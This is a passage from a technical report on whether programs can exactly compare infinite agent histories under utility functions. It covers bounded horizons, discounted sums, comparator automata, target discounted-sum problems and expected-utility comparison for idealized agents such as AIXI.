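Vanessa Kosoy stated this result in an online discussion of how to measure agency. Gurkenglas had pointed out that programs cannot compare real-valued utilities, and suggested requiring a program that takes two histories and ranks them. Kosoy replied that such a program can exist only if the utility depends on a finite number of steps, which rules out even geometric discounting.

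To prove this, suppose a program reads two histories over a finite alphabet, always halts, and correctly outputs which one is better or that they tie.

1. Combine the two histories into a single sequence of pairs, with one symbol from each history at every step. There are finitely many possible pairs, and the program halts on every such sequence. By König's lemma, as in the previous section, there is a step N that the program never reads past.
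2. Take any two histories x and x′ that agree on their first N steps. When the program compares x with x′, it reads the same symbols as when it compares x with itself, so it returns the same verdict.
3. The correct verdict on x and itself is a tie. Therefore x and x′ tie.

Nothing after step N can affect the ranking. If the alphabet has k symbols, there are k^N prefixes of length N, so the utility takes at most k^N values. Conversely, a program can decide any ranking with a bounded horizon by looking up the two prefixes in a finite table.

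Geometric discounting fails this test. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and the reward at step t has weight γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor. For any N, if two histories agree for N steps, and then one has only 1s and the other only 0s, their utilities differ by γ^N/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and N = 10,000, the difference is about 2 × 10^-42, but the histories are still not tied. The same argument rules out weights of 1/t² and any other sum in which infinitely many steps have positive weight.

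The horizon is bounded even if the agent accepts either answer when two histories are equally good. Suppose the program only ever reports that the history on its left tape is at least as good as the one on its right tape, or the reverse, and that the report is always true. The program again has a step N that it never reads past. If x and x′ agree up to step N, swapping them doesn't change what the program reads, so it gives the same answer both times. Since both answers are true, x is at least as good as x′ and x′ is at least as good as x. They therefore tie, so the horizon is bounded.

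Gurkenglas thought it "sounds like a bug" if no program can decide whether histories as simple as 000... and 111... have the same utility. Kosoy disagreed, because a program can still compare histories within any margin, and added that if a finite-state machine defined the utility, a program could compare repeating histories exactly. The proof supports Kosoy's view. An agent can make all histories exactly comparable only by becoming indifferent to everything after some step N, which is a large change to its values just to settle ties.

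### Finding the bound

An agent that has an exact comparison program can find a suitable N by running the search from the previous section on pairs of prefixes. This N may be larger than necessary, since a program might read the hundredth symbol, add it to a total and then subtract it.

*Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), Martín Escardó's post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, presents a program due to Ulrich Berger that calculates the smallest number of initial digits of an infinite binary sequence that is enough to determine another program's result. The other program must always halt and return a whole number. Escardó tried Berger's program on functions that return one digit of the sequence. The search took 0.3 seconds when the answer was 5 digits, 1.7 seconds for 6, and 9.2 seconds for 7.

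The same methods can decide whether two such functions agree on all sequences, although there are infinitely many. Someone who has written down two utilities with whole-number values can therefore check whether they are the same. Some of Escardó's faster versions took less than a hundredth of a second to distinguish the function that returns digit 2^300 from the one that returns digit 2^400.

*Seemingly impossible programs in Lean* (Breitner, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that one version of the search always finishes and finds a sequence with the required property if one exists. The proof has to assume that a bound exists, because a function in Lean need not be computable.

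### Infinite alphabets and uncomputable histories

There may be no single bound N if a percept can be any whole number, as in the earlier example where the first percept n determines which step's action matters. A program can still compare any two such histories exactly by reading n in each and then the action at step n.

Each comparison still reads only finitely many symbols. In *Sometimes all functions are continuous* (Mathematics and Computation, 2006), Andrej Bauer shows how to find how far a program reads by running it on a copy of the input that records the largest position accessed. With an infinite alphabet, this position depends on the input.

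The bound can also fail if the program only has to handle histories that some other program generates. König's lemma shows that a certain infinite history exists, but there may be no program that generates it. As a result, the set of computable binary sequences is not compact in a computable sense (*König's Lemma and the Kleene Tree*, Mathematics and Computation, 2006). The proof uses a Kleene tree, which is an infinite computable tree with no infinite computable path (*König's lemma and Kleene tree*).

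We can build one by numbering all programs and calling a string of n binary digits safe if, for every k up to n, its kth digit differs from the output of program k on input k whenever that run halts within n steps. Safe strings of every length n exist, because we can run the first n programs for n steps each and choose digits that differ from any outputs. But if program k generates a whole history, its output on input k is the history's kth digit, so the history's prefixes stop being safe once they are long enough for that run to finish.

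Now let a history be worth 2^-n if its prefixes stop being safe at step n, and 0 if they never do. A program can compare any two computable histories exactly by finding the step at which each stops being safe. The horizon is still unbounded, because by König's lemma some uncomputable history stays safe forever, and computable histories can follow it for any finite number of steps before they stop being safe. The program would run forever if it had to compare that uncomputable history with itself.

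So an agent could compare all computable histories exactly under some utilities without a bounded horizon. Discounted sums don't allow this, because ranking the previous section's computable stream, whose only reward comes when a program M halts, against 000... would again settle whether M halts.

### A program may exist that nobody can find

Every ranking with a bounded horizon has a program that decides it, but an agent that has only a program for the utility may be unable to find the one that decides the ranking. Suppose a history that starts with action 2 is worth 0, and one that starts with action 1 is worth the number from the start of the report, which is 2^-t if M halts at step t and 0 if M never halts. Only the first action affects the utility, and a single method approximates the utility for every M.

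If M halts, histories that start with action 1 are better. Otherwise, all histories tie. Each ranking has a trivial program that computes it, but a general method for computing the right ranking from the utility would solve the halting problem. Knowing that the horizon is one step would not help, because the agent would still have to find out whether two values are equal.

In general, no method can recognise a bounded horizon from a program for the utility. For any Turing machine M, we can multiply a discounted sum by a computable number that is 0 if M never halts and between 0 and 1 if it does. If M never halts, every history is worth 0, so the horizon is bounded. If M halts, the result is a discounted sum on a smaller scale, and every step matters. A method that recognised bounded horizons would therefore also recognise machines that never halt, which no method can do in general.

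### Ties between discounted streams

No program can compare every pair of discounted streams exactly, but the number of pairs on which a program fails depends on the discount factor. Suppose again that each reward is 0 or 1 and the first weight is 1.

If the discount factor γ is below 1/2, two streams tie only if they are identical. If streams x and y first differ at step k, where x has a 1 and y has a 0, then x is ahead by γ^(k−1) at that step. After that, y can gain at most γ^k + γ^(k+1) + ... = γ^k/(1 − γ), which is less than γ^(k−1) when γ < 1/2. For example, with a discount factor of 1/3, the stream 1000... is worth 1, while 0111... is worth 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1/2.

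If every reward is 0 or 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1/2, the first place where two reward streams differ decides which one the agent prefers, as in alphabetical order. The ranking is therefore the same for every such γ. Boker and Henzinger (2025) prove the result in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* as a fact about writing numbers in base 1/γ with only the digits 0 and 1. A program can compare two streams exactly by reading both until they differ. It runs forever only if the streams are identical, and then the agent is indifferent between them.

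When the discount factor is exactly 1/2, the streams 1000... and 0111... are both worth 1. This is the same tie as in the toy environment, but with different rewards, and no finite prefix is enough to confirm it. If the second stream's reward at step 50 turns out to be 0 instead of 1, and the rest are unchanged, that stream is worth 2^-49 less than the first.

Two streams can tie in this way only if, after a shared beginning, one continues with 1000... and the other with 0111..., which makes them two binary expansions of the same number. According to *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, this happens only for dyadic numbers, which are whole numbers divided by a power of 2. At the first position where two streams differ, a program can therefore confirm that the stream with the 1 is at least as good. It can confirm that this stream is strictly better once it finds a later 1 in that stream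 or a later 0 in the other.

When the discount factor is above 1/2, the first difference no longer decides which history is better, because later rewards can outweigh it. With a discount factor of 2/3, 1000... is worth 1 and 0111... is worth 2. Ties also become common. A discount factor of about 0.618 satisfies γ + γ² = 1, so the rewards 1, 0, 0 are worth exactly as much as 0, 1, 1. Replacing one of these blocks with the other anywhere in a history doesn't change the history's utility.

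Ties need not follow such a simple pattern. As Boker and Henzinger explain, when the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is the value of some stream. One can construct the stream by tracking the value still needed, in units of the current step's weight. The next reward is 1 if at least 1 is needed, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting that reward and dividing by γ gives the value needed at the next step.

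Suppose the discount factor is 2/3 and we want a stream that starts with 0 but ties with 1000... After the initial 0, the rest of the stream must be worth 3/2. The procedure gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on. From then on, the value still needed is always an odd number divided by a power of 2, and the power grows at every step. The value therefore never reaches 0 and never repeats, so the stream never settles into a repeating pattern, even though the stream it ties with does.

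With this discount factor, every stream except 000... and 111... ties with infinitely many others. When the value still needed is between 1 and 2, the next reward can be either 0 or 1, because later rewards can supply the rest. If the value is below 1, it grows by half at each step until it enters this range. If it is above 2, its distance from the maximum of 3 grows in the same way, so there is always a later step where either reward is possible.

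The threshold of 1/2 applies only when there are two possible rewards. With more, let d be the smallest gap between two different rewards and D the largest. The first step at which two histories' rewards differ gives one history a lead of at least d, and later steps can reverse at most Dγ/(1 − γ), so that first difference determines which history ranks higher whenever γ is below d/(d + D). For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 the threshold is 1/3, and at γ = 1/3 the streams 1000... and 0222... tie. For whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 the threshold is 1/11, and an agent that gives much weight to the future has a γ far above that.

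Even finding out which values are possible can be difficult. Boker and Henzinger ask whether an infinite stream made up of two given rewards can have a discounted sum exactly equal to a given fraction. The answer is easy to compute for discount factors of 1/2 or more. They also solve the problem for 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, but leave it open for other fractions below 1/2.

### Cutting the utility off

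To compare discounted streams within a margin, an agent can ignore everything after a suitable step. With rewards of 0 and 1, the steps after n are worth at most γ^n/(1 − γ), so the agent needs the smallest n for which this is no more than the margin. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, the condition is

0.99^n / 0.01 ≤ 0.01, or 0.99^n ≤ 0.0001.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ 916.4, so 917 steps are enough. The rest of the history is then worth at most 0.00994. The agent adds up the first 917 weighted rewards of each history and prefers the one with the larger total. Each history is worth at least its total and at most 0.01 more. So if the total for x is at least the total for y, x is worth at least as much as y minus 0.01.

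The number of steps grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1, and only slowly as the margin shrinks:

| Discount factor | Steps for a margin of 0.01 | Steps for a margin of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 16,111 |

These counts depend on the scale of the utility. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible history is worth 100, so a margin of 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the range. If we divide all weights by 100, so that the best history is worth 1, the algorithm has to read only 459 steps for the same margin. If the first weight is still 1 but rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, it has to read 986 steps, because the unread part can lower a history's value as well as raise it.

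The truncated utility ranks histories by fractions, so the ranking is complete and transitive. It is also decidable. For the discount factor 0.99, the two totals are fractions over a common denominator with 1,833 digits, and a computer can compare them easily. The ranking has a bounded horizon, as the theorem requires of any ranking that a program can always decide.

The truncated ranking can still reverse a strict preference. Suppose x gives a single reward at step 917, and y gives a reward at every step from 918 on. The truncated ranking puts x first by about 0.0001, although y is better by about 0.0098. The ranking can also break a tie. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a cut-off at eight steps, 1000... has a total of 1 and 0111... has a total of 127/128, though both full streams are worth 1.

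For computable utilities that are not sums, the agent can use the general comparison within a margin described at the start of the report. If the alphabet is finite, the agent can again compute a cut-off step from the margin. Similarly, Ziegler notes in lecture slides on computing with real numbers that when the set of possible inputs is compact, a program can compute the longest running time for each precision.

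### When values come from programs

Truncation works well because the agent reads the histories themselves. But sometimes, and often when comparing gambles, it has only two programs that approximate two values. When the values are close, the verdict can depend on which programs supply them. In Bauer's example, a program that returns the first digit of a decimal expansion gives 0 for 0.999... and 1 for 1.000..., although both expansions represent the number 1. Brauße, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics, Logic, and Verification of Exact Real Computation*, call such a computation "nonextensional" because its result depends on the code for a number and not only on the number.

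No program can always halt with a verdict that is true within a margin of 0.01 and depends only on the two numbers. Suppose one could. Fix one number at 0 and move the other gradually from −1 to 1. The verdict must favour 0 at the start and the other number at the end, so both verdicts occur arbitrarily close to some point z. When the second number is z, the program halts after reading finitely many approximations. If these are slightly more accurate than required, they are also valid approximations to every number close enough to z. The program must then return the same verdict for all those numbers, which contradicts the choice of z. This argument does not apply to histories over a finite alphabet, because a program reads their symbols exactly and one history cannot be changed gradually into another.

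Storing extra information with each number does not solve the problem either. A commenter on Bauer's post suggested recording each number's sign (positive, negative or zero) alongside its digits. Bauer answered that subtraction would then become uncomputable. To subtract y from x, a program would have to produce the sign of x − y, which would reveal whether x and y are equal.

The final result can still be predictable when the outcome of a comparison is not. *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (2024) gives the example of computing the absolute value of x to within 2^-n. A program tests in parallel whether x is less than 2^-(n+1), in which case it uses −x, and whether x is greater than −2^-(n+1), in which case it uses x. At least one test succeeds. If x is close to 0, either test may finish first, but both results are accurate enough. An agent can compute the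 value of its better option in the same way.

Comparison within a margin is also not transitive. Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 times the margin. A comparison may correctly return that the option worth 0 is at least as good as the one worth 0.6, to within the margin, and that the one worth 0.6 is at least as good as the one worth 1.2, to within the margin. But the option worth 0 is worse than the one worth 1.2 by more than the margin. An agent that starts with the best option and accepts every exchange that passes such a comparison could end up with the worst. With 101 options spaced this way, it could lose 60 times the margin.

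Human preferences raise a similar problem. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, because people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences in utility. In Luce's example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. A row of cups runs from the first to the second, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, and so is indifferent between each cup and the next.

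In Luce's semiorder model, one option is better than another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Strict preference is then transitive, although indifference is not. But a program still cannot always decide which option is better, because the difficult case is now a difference equal to the threshold instead of a difference of 0. If one option has utility 0 and another has utility equal to the threshold plus the number that is positive exactly when M halts, deciding whether the second is better means deciding whether M halts.

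An agent with a finite list of options can avoid the drift by approximating each value once, to within half the margin, and using that fraction in all later comparisons. Because fractions are ordered transitively, the agent's preferences cannot form a cycle, and the option with the largest fraction is within one margin of the best, however long the list is. The ranking still depends on the programs that supplied the values, and two options with equal values may be ranked differently.

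## Restricting the problem so that exact comparison works

An agent can compare histories exactly without a bounded horizon if it limits which histories it compares. Gurkenglas's two histories, 000... and 111..., have short finite descriptions. A program that receives these descriptions instead of two infinite tapes can calculate both utilities as fractions and compare them.

### Repeating histories

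A history is eventually periodic if it consists of a finite head followed by a loop that repeats forever. Suppose that the rewards and the discount factor γ are fractions, and that the first weight is 1. Let the head have m steps and a discounted sum of H, and let the loop have p steps and a discounted sum of L when it starts at weight 1. Each pass through the loop is worth γ^p times the pass before it, so summing the geometric series gives

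utility = H + γ^m × L/(1 − γ^p).

Everything on the right is a fraction, so a program can compare any two such utilities exactly:

| Discount factor | First stream | Second stream | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 000... is worth 0 | 111... is worth 100 | Second is better |
| 1/2 | 1000... is worth 1 | 0111... is worth 1 | Tie |
| 1/2 | 1010... is worth 4/3 | 0202... is worth 4/3 | Tie |
| 2/3 | 1010... is worth 9/5 | 011011... is worth 30/19 | First is better |

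The fractions stay manageable. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) show in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* that if γ = q/p in lowest terms and the rewards are whole numbers, the denominator is at most (p^b − q^b) × p^a for a head of length a and a loop of length b. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a head and loop of ten steps each, this bound has 39 digits.

The program must receive each history's finite head and repeating loop as input. If it can only read the histories one step at a time, it cannot confirm that 1000... and 0111... tie at a discount factor of 1/2, even if both are guaranteed to be eventually periodic, because the second history could still switch to 0s after the steps it has read.

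### Finite-state utilities

Kosoy suggests using a finite-state machine to define the utility, an approach that covers more than plain reward streams. The machine reads a history one symbol at a time. At each step, its current state and the symbol it has just read alone determine the reward it outputs and which of its finitely many states it moves to. The utility is the discounted sum of these rewards.

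If the history repeats, the rewards eventually repeat too. Among any k + 1 passes through the loop, a machine with k states must start two in the same state, and its rewards repeat from then on. For example, suppose a machine outputs a reward of 1 at every third press of a button, and the agent presses the button at every second step. The history then repeats every two steps and the rewards repeat every six. With a discount factor of 1/2, the first reward is worth 1/32, so the utility is (1/32)/(1 − 1/64) = 2/63.

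With finite descriptions, an agent can compare even utilities that no program reading tapes can compare within a useful margin. For the button utility, it checks whether the head or the loop contains a press. The long-run average reward is the average over the loop. To test whether x overtakes y, the agent compares the two loop averages. If they are equal, the difference between the running totals eventually repeats, and x overtakes y exactly when that difference is positive throughout one repetition.

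### Comparator automata

The formula for repeating histories compares one pair at a time. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi, 2018) introduced a finite machine that represents the whole ranking. A comparator automaton reads one reward from each of two streams at every step and accepts the pair if the first discounted sum is no greater than the second. It is a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite input if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.

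The original construction guesses the digits of the difference between the two sums, along with the carries. The 2021 paper's simpler construction compares a single stream with a fixed threshold. We can use it to compare two streams x and y by applying it to their differences. Let the rewards be whole numbers from 0 to μ, and let d = 1/γ be a whole number.

1. Start with a gap of 0.
2. At each step, multiply the gap by d, then add x's reward and subtract y's. The gap is now x's lead so far, in units of the current step's weight.
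3. In these units, all later steps together can change the lead by at most μ/(d − 1). If the gap is greater than this limit, x is better whatever follows. If it is less than minus the limit, y is better.
4. If the gap stays within the limits forever, the streams tie, because the units shrink towards 0.

Since d is a whole number, the gap is always a whole number too, and only finitely many whole numbers lie within the limits. The automaton needs one state for each of them and two more for the final verdicts. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, the limit is 1 and there are five states. From the three undecided ones, the automaton moves as follows:

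| Current gap | Only y gets a reward | Equal rewards | Only x gets a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | y is better | y is better | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | x is better | x is better |

If x is 1000... and y is 0111..., the gap becomes 1 at the first step and stays there, so the streams tie. If y's reward at step 50 is 0 instead, the automaton moves to "x is better" at that step. We make every state accepting except "x is better", so the automaton accepts exactly the pairs in which x is no better than y. Other choices of accepting states give an automaton for ties or for strict preference.

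This is consistent with the impossibility of exact comparison on arbitrary tapes, because a comparator never halts. It accepts the tied pair by staying at gap 1 forever, and an observer can't tell at any step whether it will leave. Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that, for every discount factor, a finite prefix can confirm a strict difference between two discounted sums, as with computable reals in general. The comparator gives an answer in finite time only if the streams have suitable finite descriptions. For two eventually periodic streams, a program can run the comparator until its state and the positions in both loops recur together, then check whether the repeating part contains an accepting state.

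Comparators can also reduce the arithmetic needed. The 2021 paper tests them on about 290 two-player games with a discount factor of 1/2. A standard method, which calculates the exact optimal cost, solved only games with fewer than 200 states. The comparator method, which only decides whether a player can keep the cost within a threshold, solved games with more than 50,000 states.

### Discount factors without a comparator

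Bansal and colleagues prove that, for a rational discount factor γ, a finite comparator exists exactly when 1/γ is a whole number. The largest such γ below 1 is 1/2, so no finite comparator exists for factors such as 0.9 and 0.99.

A discount factor of 2/3 shows why. The stream 1000... ties with a stream that starts 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and never settles into a repeating pattern, as the previous section showed. On this pair the gap is 1, 1/2, 3/4, 1/8, 3/16 and so on. The denominator doubles at every step, so no gap occurs twice. A machine with finitely many states must be in the same state at two different gaps, and from then on it treats every continuation alike. But a continuation that produces an exact tie from the smaller gap leaves x strictly ahead from the larger one. The machine gives both the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. (If the automaton can guess, the same argument applies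 to the set of states it might be in.)

The theorem requires enough different rewards. Its proof uses the whole numbers from 0 to 1/γ, which are 0, 1 and 2 when the discount factor γ is 2/5. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, the first reward that differs between two histories decides their ranking at this discount factor, and a comparator with three states is enough.

The theorem does not cover irrational discount factors, some of which have comparators. One example is γ ≈ 0.618, which satisfies γ + γ² = 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the only undecided gaps are 0, ±0.618, ±1 and ±1.618 (to three decimals), so a comparator needs only nine states.

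A finite machine can compare histories for some larger rational discount factors if the agent accepts a margin. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022) constructs such a machine for discount factors of the form 1/(1 + 2^-k) by allowing only gaps that are multiples of a fixed small fraction. When k = 6, the discount factor is about 0.985, and the machine has a little over a million states for a margin of 1/128 and rewards of 0 and 1.

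Undiscounted comparison needs unlimited memory. Bansal and colleagues study the overtaking criterion, which they call prefix-average comparison. No finite automaton can recognise it, because one stream's lead can grow without limit. An automaton with a stack can recognise it by storing the size of the lead on the stack and guessing the step after which stream x stays ahead.

### Whether one pattern beats another

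Gurkenglas also asked whether a program could decide if some history matching one pattern is better than every history matching another. Here a pattern is any set of histories that a Büchi automaton recognises, such as "the agent presses the button infinitely often". When a comparator exists, standard operations on automata answer the question:

1. Build an automaton that accepts a pair x, y if x matches the first pattern, y matches the second, and x is no better than y.
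2. Remove y from its input, so that it accepts x if at least one suitable y exists.
3. Check whether any history that matches the first pattern is not accepted. Such a history beats everything in the second pattern.

If there is such a history, there is also an eventually periodic one, so the program can print an example.

The question is decidable for every rational discount factor, even without a comparator, because it only concerns the best that each pattern allows. For each pattern, a program can compute the least upper bound of the utilities. This bound is the utility of some eventually periodic history, so the limit on denominators lets the program recover the exact fraction from a close enough approximation. If the bounds differ, the pattern with the higher bound wins. If they are equal, the first pattern wins only if one of its histories reaches the bound and none of the second pattern's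 histories does. To check this, the program takes each pattern's automaton, deletes every transition that gives up some attainable value, and tests whether the automaton still accepts any history.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 1/2, only 1000... matches the first pattern, and the second pattern is "starts with 0 and contains at least one more 0". Histories such as 01110111... and 0111111101... match the second pattern, and delaying the extra 0 brings their utilities as close to 1 as we like. The only history starting with 0 that reaches 1 is 0111..., which doesn't match because it has no second 0. So 1000..., which is worth exactly 1, beats every history in the second pattern. If we dropped the requirement of another 0, this would no longer be true, because 0111... would match and tie with 1000....

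Comparators matter more when the two histories are linked. One might ask whether, for every sequence of percepts, some history matching the second pattern has those percepts and is at least as good as any match for the first. Comparing each pattern's best value does not answer this, because the best history may depend on the percepts. The three-step method answers it when 1/γ is a whole number. For other rational discount factors, Bansal and colleagues describe the general problem, called discounted-sum inclusion, as open. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) develops an anytime algorithm for it.

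### Hitting a value exactly

Finding the best value is easier than deciding whether any history has a given intermediate value. An agent faces the second problem if it wants to know whether it could be exactly indifferent between a fixed outcome and some history of a certain kind. The second problem is the target discounted-sum problem, which Boker and Henzinger first published with Jan Otop in 2015 and which the previous section described for two rewards.

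With rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor below 1/2, the previous section's step-by-step construction finds the only stream that could have the required value. For example, with a discount factor of 2/5, the largest possible value is 5/3. If the target is 25/21, the first reward must be 1, which leaves a needed value of 10/21. The next reward must be 0, and the needed value is then 25/21 again, so the rewards repeat and the stream 1010... has the target value. If the target is 1/2, the value still needed after 13 steps is about 1.97, which is more than 5/3, so no stream has a value of exactly 1/2.

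The search might also run forever without repeating or failing. Boker and Henzinger prove that a program can always decide whether an eventually periodic stream hits the target, because once the denominator of the needed value starts to grow, no later value can equal an earlier one. The remaining problem is to decide whether a non-repeating stream hits it. For a discount factor of 2/5, they do not know whether any fraction is the value of a non-repeating stream of 0s and 1s. If no fraction is, the problem is solved for this factor.

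Requiring the rewards to follow a pattern can make an easy case hard. With a discount factor of 2/3 and no pattern, every target from 0 to 3 is possible. But if every second reward must be 0, the remaining rewards have a discount factor of 4/9, which is below 1/2 and not of the form 1/n. When the factor is 1/n, the problem remains decidable with any number of rewards and any pattern.

The general problem was still open in September 2026, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026), which solves a version with probabilities. The paper's algorithm computes the exact probability that the rewards from a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, have a given discounted sum. The main step is to prove that streams whose needed values never settle into a finite set have a total probability of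 0. The algorithm can then ignore those streams, which make the original problem hard, and follow the rest with a finite automaton.

This also helps with strict comparisons. Suppose a coin toss decides between the reward sequences 1000... and 0000..., the discount factor is 1/2, and we want the probability that the utility exceeds 1. That probability is 0, but no prefix of 1000... rules out a later reward, so truncation leaves a probability of 1/2 undecided at every length. Bertrand and colleagues compute the probability of an exact tie and subtract it, after which the uncertainty shrinks to 0.

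The problem becomes difficult again when an agent chooses actions to make its discounted sum equal the target. Bertrand and colleagues can compute the highest probability of success for policies with finite memory, but they also give an example in which a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1 and every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0. Computing the highest probability over all policies remains open, because an algorithm for it would also solve the original problem.

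### Histories that come from programs

Many computable histories never become periodic, but each has a program that generates it. The Kleene-tree utility from the previous section gives a history 2^-n if its prefixes stop being safe at step n. With this utility, an algorithm can compare any two computable histories exactly from their programs, although no single horizon is long enough for every comparison.

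According to *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020), Kleene presented such a tree in a 1953 lecture to show that the axioms of Brouwer's intuitionism fail if every function is computable. The tree conflicts with Brouwer's fan theorem, which takes the place of König's lemma in that system and would give a single bound.

Having a history's code as well as its symbols does not let the agent decide any more comparisons, provided the decision procedure always halts. This follows from a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and of Ceitin. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, explain that if a program can decide a property of computable sequences from their code, another can decide it just by running the code and reading the output. Two histories read together form one sequence of pairs, so the theorem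 covers comparisons. The Kleene-tree utility is consistent with the theorem, because the comparison only needs the symbols up to the steps at which the two histories stop being safe.

The theorem also limits which utilities can be exactly comparable on all computable histories, because some program must be able to compare those histories by reading only their symbols. When this program compares a computable history h with itself, it stops after reading finitely many symbols, so every computable history that agrees with h up to the last symbol read must tie with h. Each computable history therefore has its own horizon, after which differences don't affect the comparison, even if the horizons have no common bound. Discounted sums don't meet this condition, because a change at any later step, however small its weight, breaks the tie.

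Reversing the sign of the Kleene-tree utility gives a computable utility with no best computable history. Every computable history is then worth less than 0, and an agent can always find a better one by following safe prefixes for longer. Only uncomputable histories reach the maximum of 0. The equivalent result in constructive mathematics is that a uniformly continuous function on binary sequences can be positive everywhere and still have a greatest lower bound of 0, which *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) derives from a Kleene tree.

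Code can help when the agent only needs to confirm a preference that holds. Friedberg found the first property of this kind in 1958, and the same can happen with a utility. Call a number n simple if some program shorter than ½ log₂ n bits prints it. Let a history be worth 1 if it is 000... or if its first 1 comes at a simple step, and 0 otherwise. The first step counts as not simple, so 1000... is worth 0.

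Suppose an agent has a k-bit program that generates x and wants to confirm that x is better than 1000.... It reads x up to a step so late that any later number with a description of about k bits is simple. If it finds only 0s, x is worth 1, because either x is 000... or the program gives a short description of the step where the first 1 appears. If it finds a 1, it searches for a short program that prints that step's number. An agent that can only read the symbols could not confirm that 000... is better than 1000..., because most later steps are not simple, and a history whose first 1 appears at one of those steps is worth 0.

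Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, for properties like this, the only useful information the code adds to the symbols is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that generates the history.

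## Comparing gambles and policies by expected utility

An agent generally picks a policy rather than a history, and chance in the environment turns that policy into a gamble over many histories. The usual way to compare gambles is by expected utility, the average of the histories' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The comparisons an agent can make therefore depend on its beliefs as well as its utility function. If both are computable, the agent can confirm any strict preference between two policies and can always compare them within a margin. If its beliefs meet only a weaker condition than computability, it may be unable to compare policies even within a margin.

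### Computable beliefs

A probability distribution over histories is computable if a program can approximate the probability of any prefix as closely as required. Suppose the alphabet has k symbols and the utility is computable. A program can calculate the expected utility to within ε as follows:

1. Use the search described earlier to find a length N such that the first N steps fix the utility to within ε/2. For each prefix of length N, record a fraction within ε/2 of the utility of every history that starts with it.
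2. Choose a whole number B at least as large as the size of every recorded fraction. Approximate the probability of each prefix to within ε/(2B × k^N).
3. Multiply each recorded fraction by its approximate probability, and add up the products.

Recording one fraction for all histories that share a prefix causes an error of at most ε/2. Approximating the probabilities changes each of the k^N products by at most ε/(2 × k^N), which adds at most another ε/2.

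The probability of a prefix under a policy is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the actions and those that the environment assigns to the percepts. A computable policy in a computable environment therefore has a computable expected utility, and the procedures for computable reals from the start of the report apply to it.

The method can be too slow to use. With two symbols and the 917 steps that a discount factor of 0.99 required earlier, there are about 10^276 prefixes. When utility is a discounted sum, an agent can instead add up the expected discounted reward at each step, which is often much easier to calculate.

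A bounded horizon is enough for an algorithm to compare histories exactly, but not gambles. Let a history be worth 1 if the first percept is "win" and 0 otherwise. One policy wins with probability 1/2. The other wins with probability 1/2 + x, where x is 2^-(t+1) if a program M halts at step t, and 0 if M never halts. A program can approximate both probabilities, but the second policy is better exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether it is better would solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to any computable utility that is not constant, using gambles between two histories with different utilities. Exact comparison therefore requires a restriction on the probabilities too. For example, if the horizon is bounded and the agent receives every probability as a fraction, the expected utilities are also fractions, which an algorithm can compare exactly.

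### Environments that may stop

AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, has weaker beliefs than these. It maximizes expected reward under the universal prior, a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments that gives simpler ones more weight. In such an environment, a program may be able to approximate the probability of a sequence of percepts only from below.

Some of these environments stop sending percepts. For example, an environment might run a program M and send its first percept only when M halts, so the agent waits forever if M never halts. Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions, so the mixture has to include programs that don't. The mixture's probabilities therefore form a semimeasure, in which the continuations of a history may have a smaller total probability than the history itself. If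 a history has probability 1/2 and its only possible continuations have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining 1/8 is called the semimeasure loss.

If no probability were missing, lower semicomputable beliefs would be computable. When the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length add up to exactly 1, a program can raise its lower estimates until they add up to more than 1 − ε, at which point each estimate is less than ε too low. When an unknown amount of probability is missing, the true total is unknown, so the program can't bound its errors this way.

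If rewards are never negative, a program can approximate a policy's expected discounted reward from below, so it can confirm that the value exceeds a given fraction. It cannot in general confirm that one policy is better than another, because its estimate for the other may still rise. With a halting oracle, it could confirm every strict preference and compare policies to within any margin of error. The same comparisons need no oracle when beliefs are computable. Without the oracle, the program can still keep choosing the policy with the higher current estimate. If the values differ, it eventually settles on the better policy, but it cannot in general confirm that its choice is final.

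After observing the environment, the agent updates its beliefs by dividing by the probability of what it has seen, which a program can also only approximate from below. The quotient may go up or down as the estimates improve, so it is limit computable. The agent can skip the division when choosing between policies, because it would divide every policy's value by the same number.

### What a reward is worth if the history ends

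If an agent's interaction with its environment may end, we need a rule for how to treat the rewards it received before the end. Leike and Hutter compare two definitions of a policy's value. Let P(h) be the probability of a finite history h under the policy, r_t the reward at step t, and γ_t the weight of that reward.

The iterative value is the limit, as m grows, of the sum over all histories h of length m of

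P(h) × (γ₁r₁ + ... + γ_m r_m).

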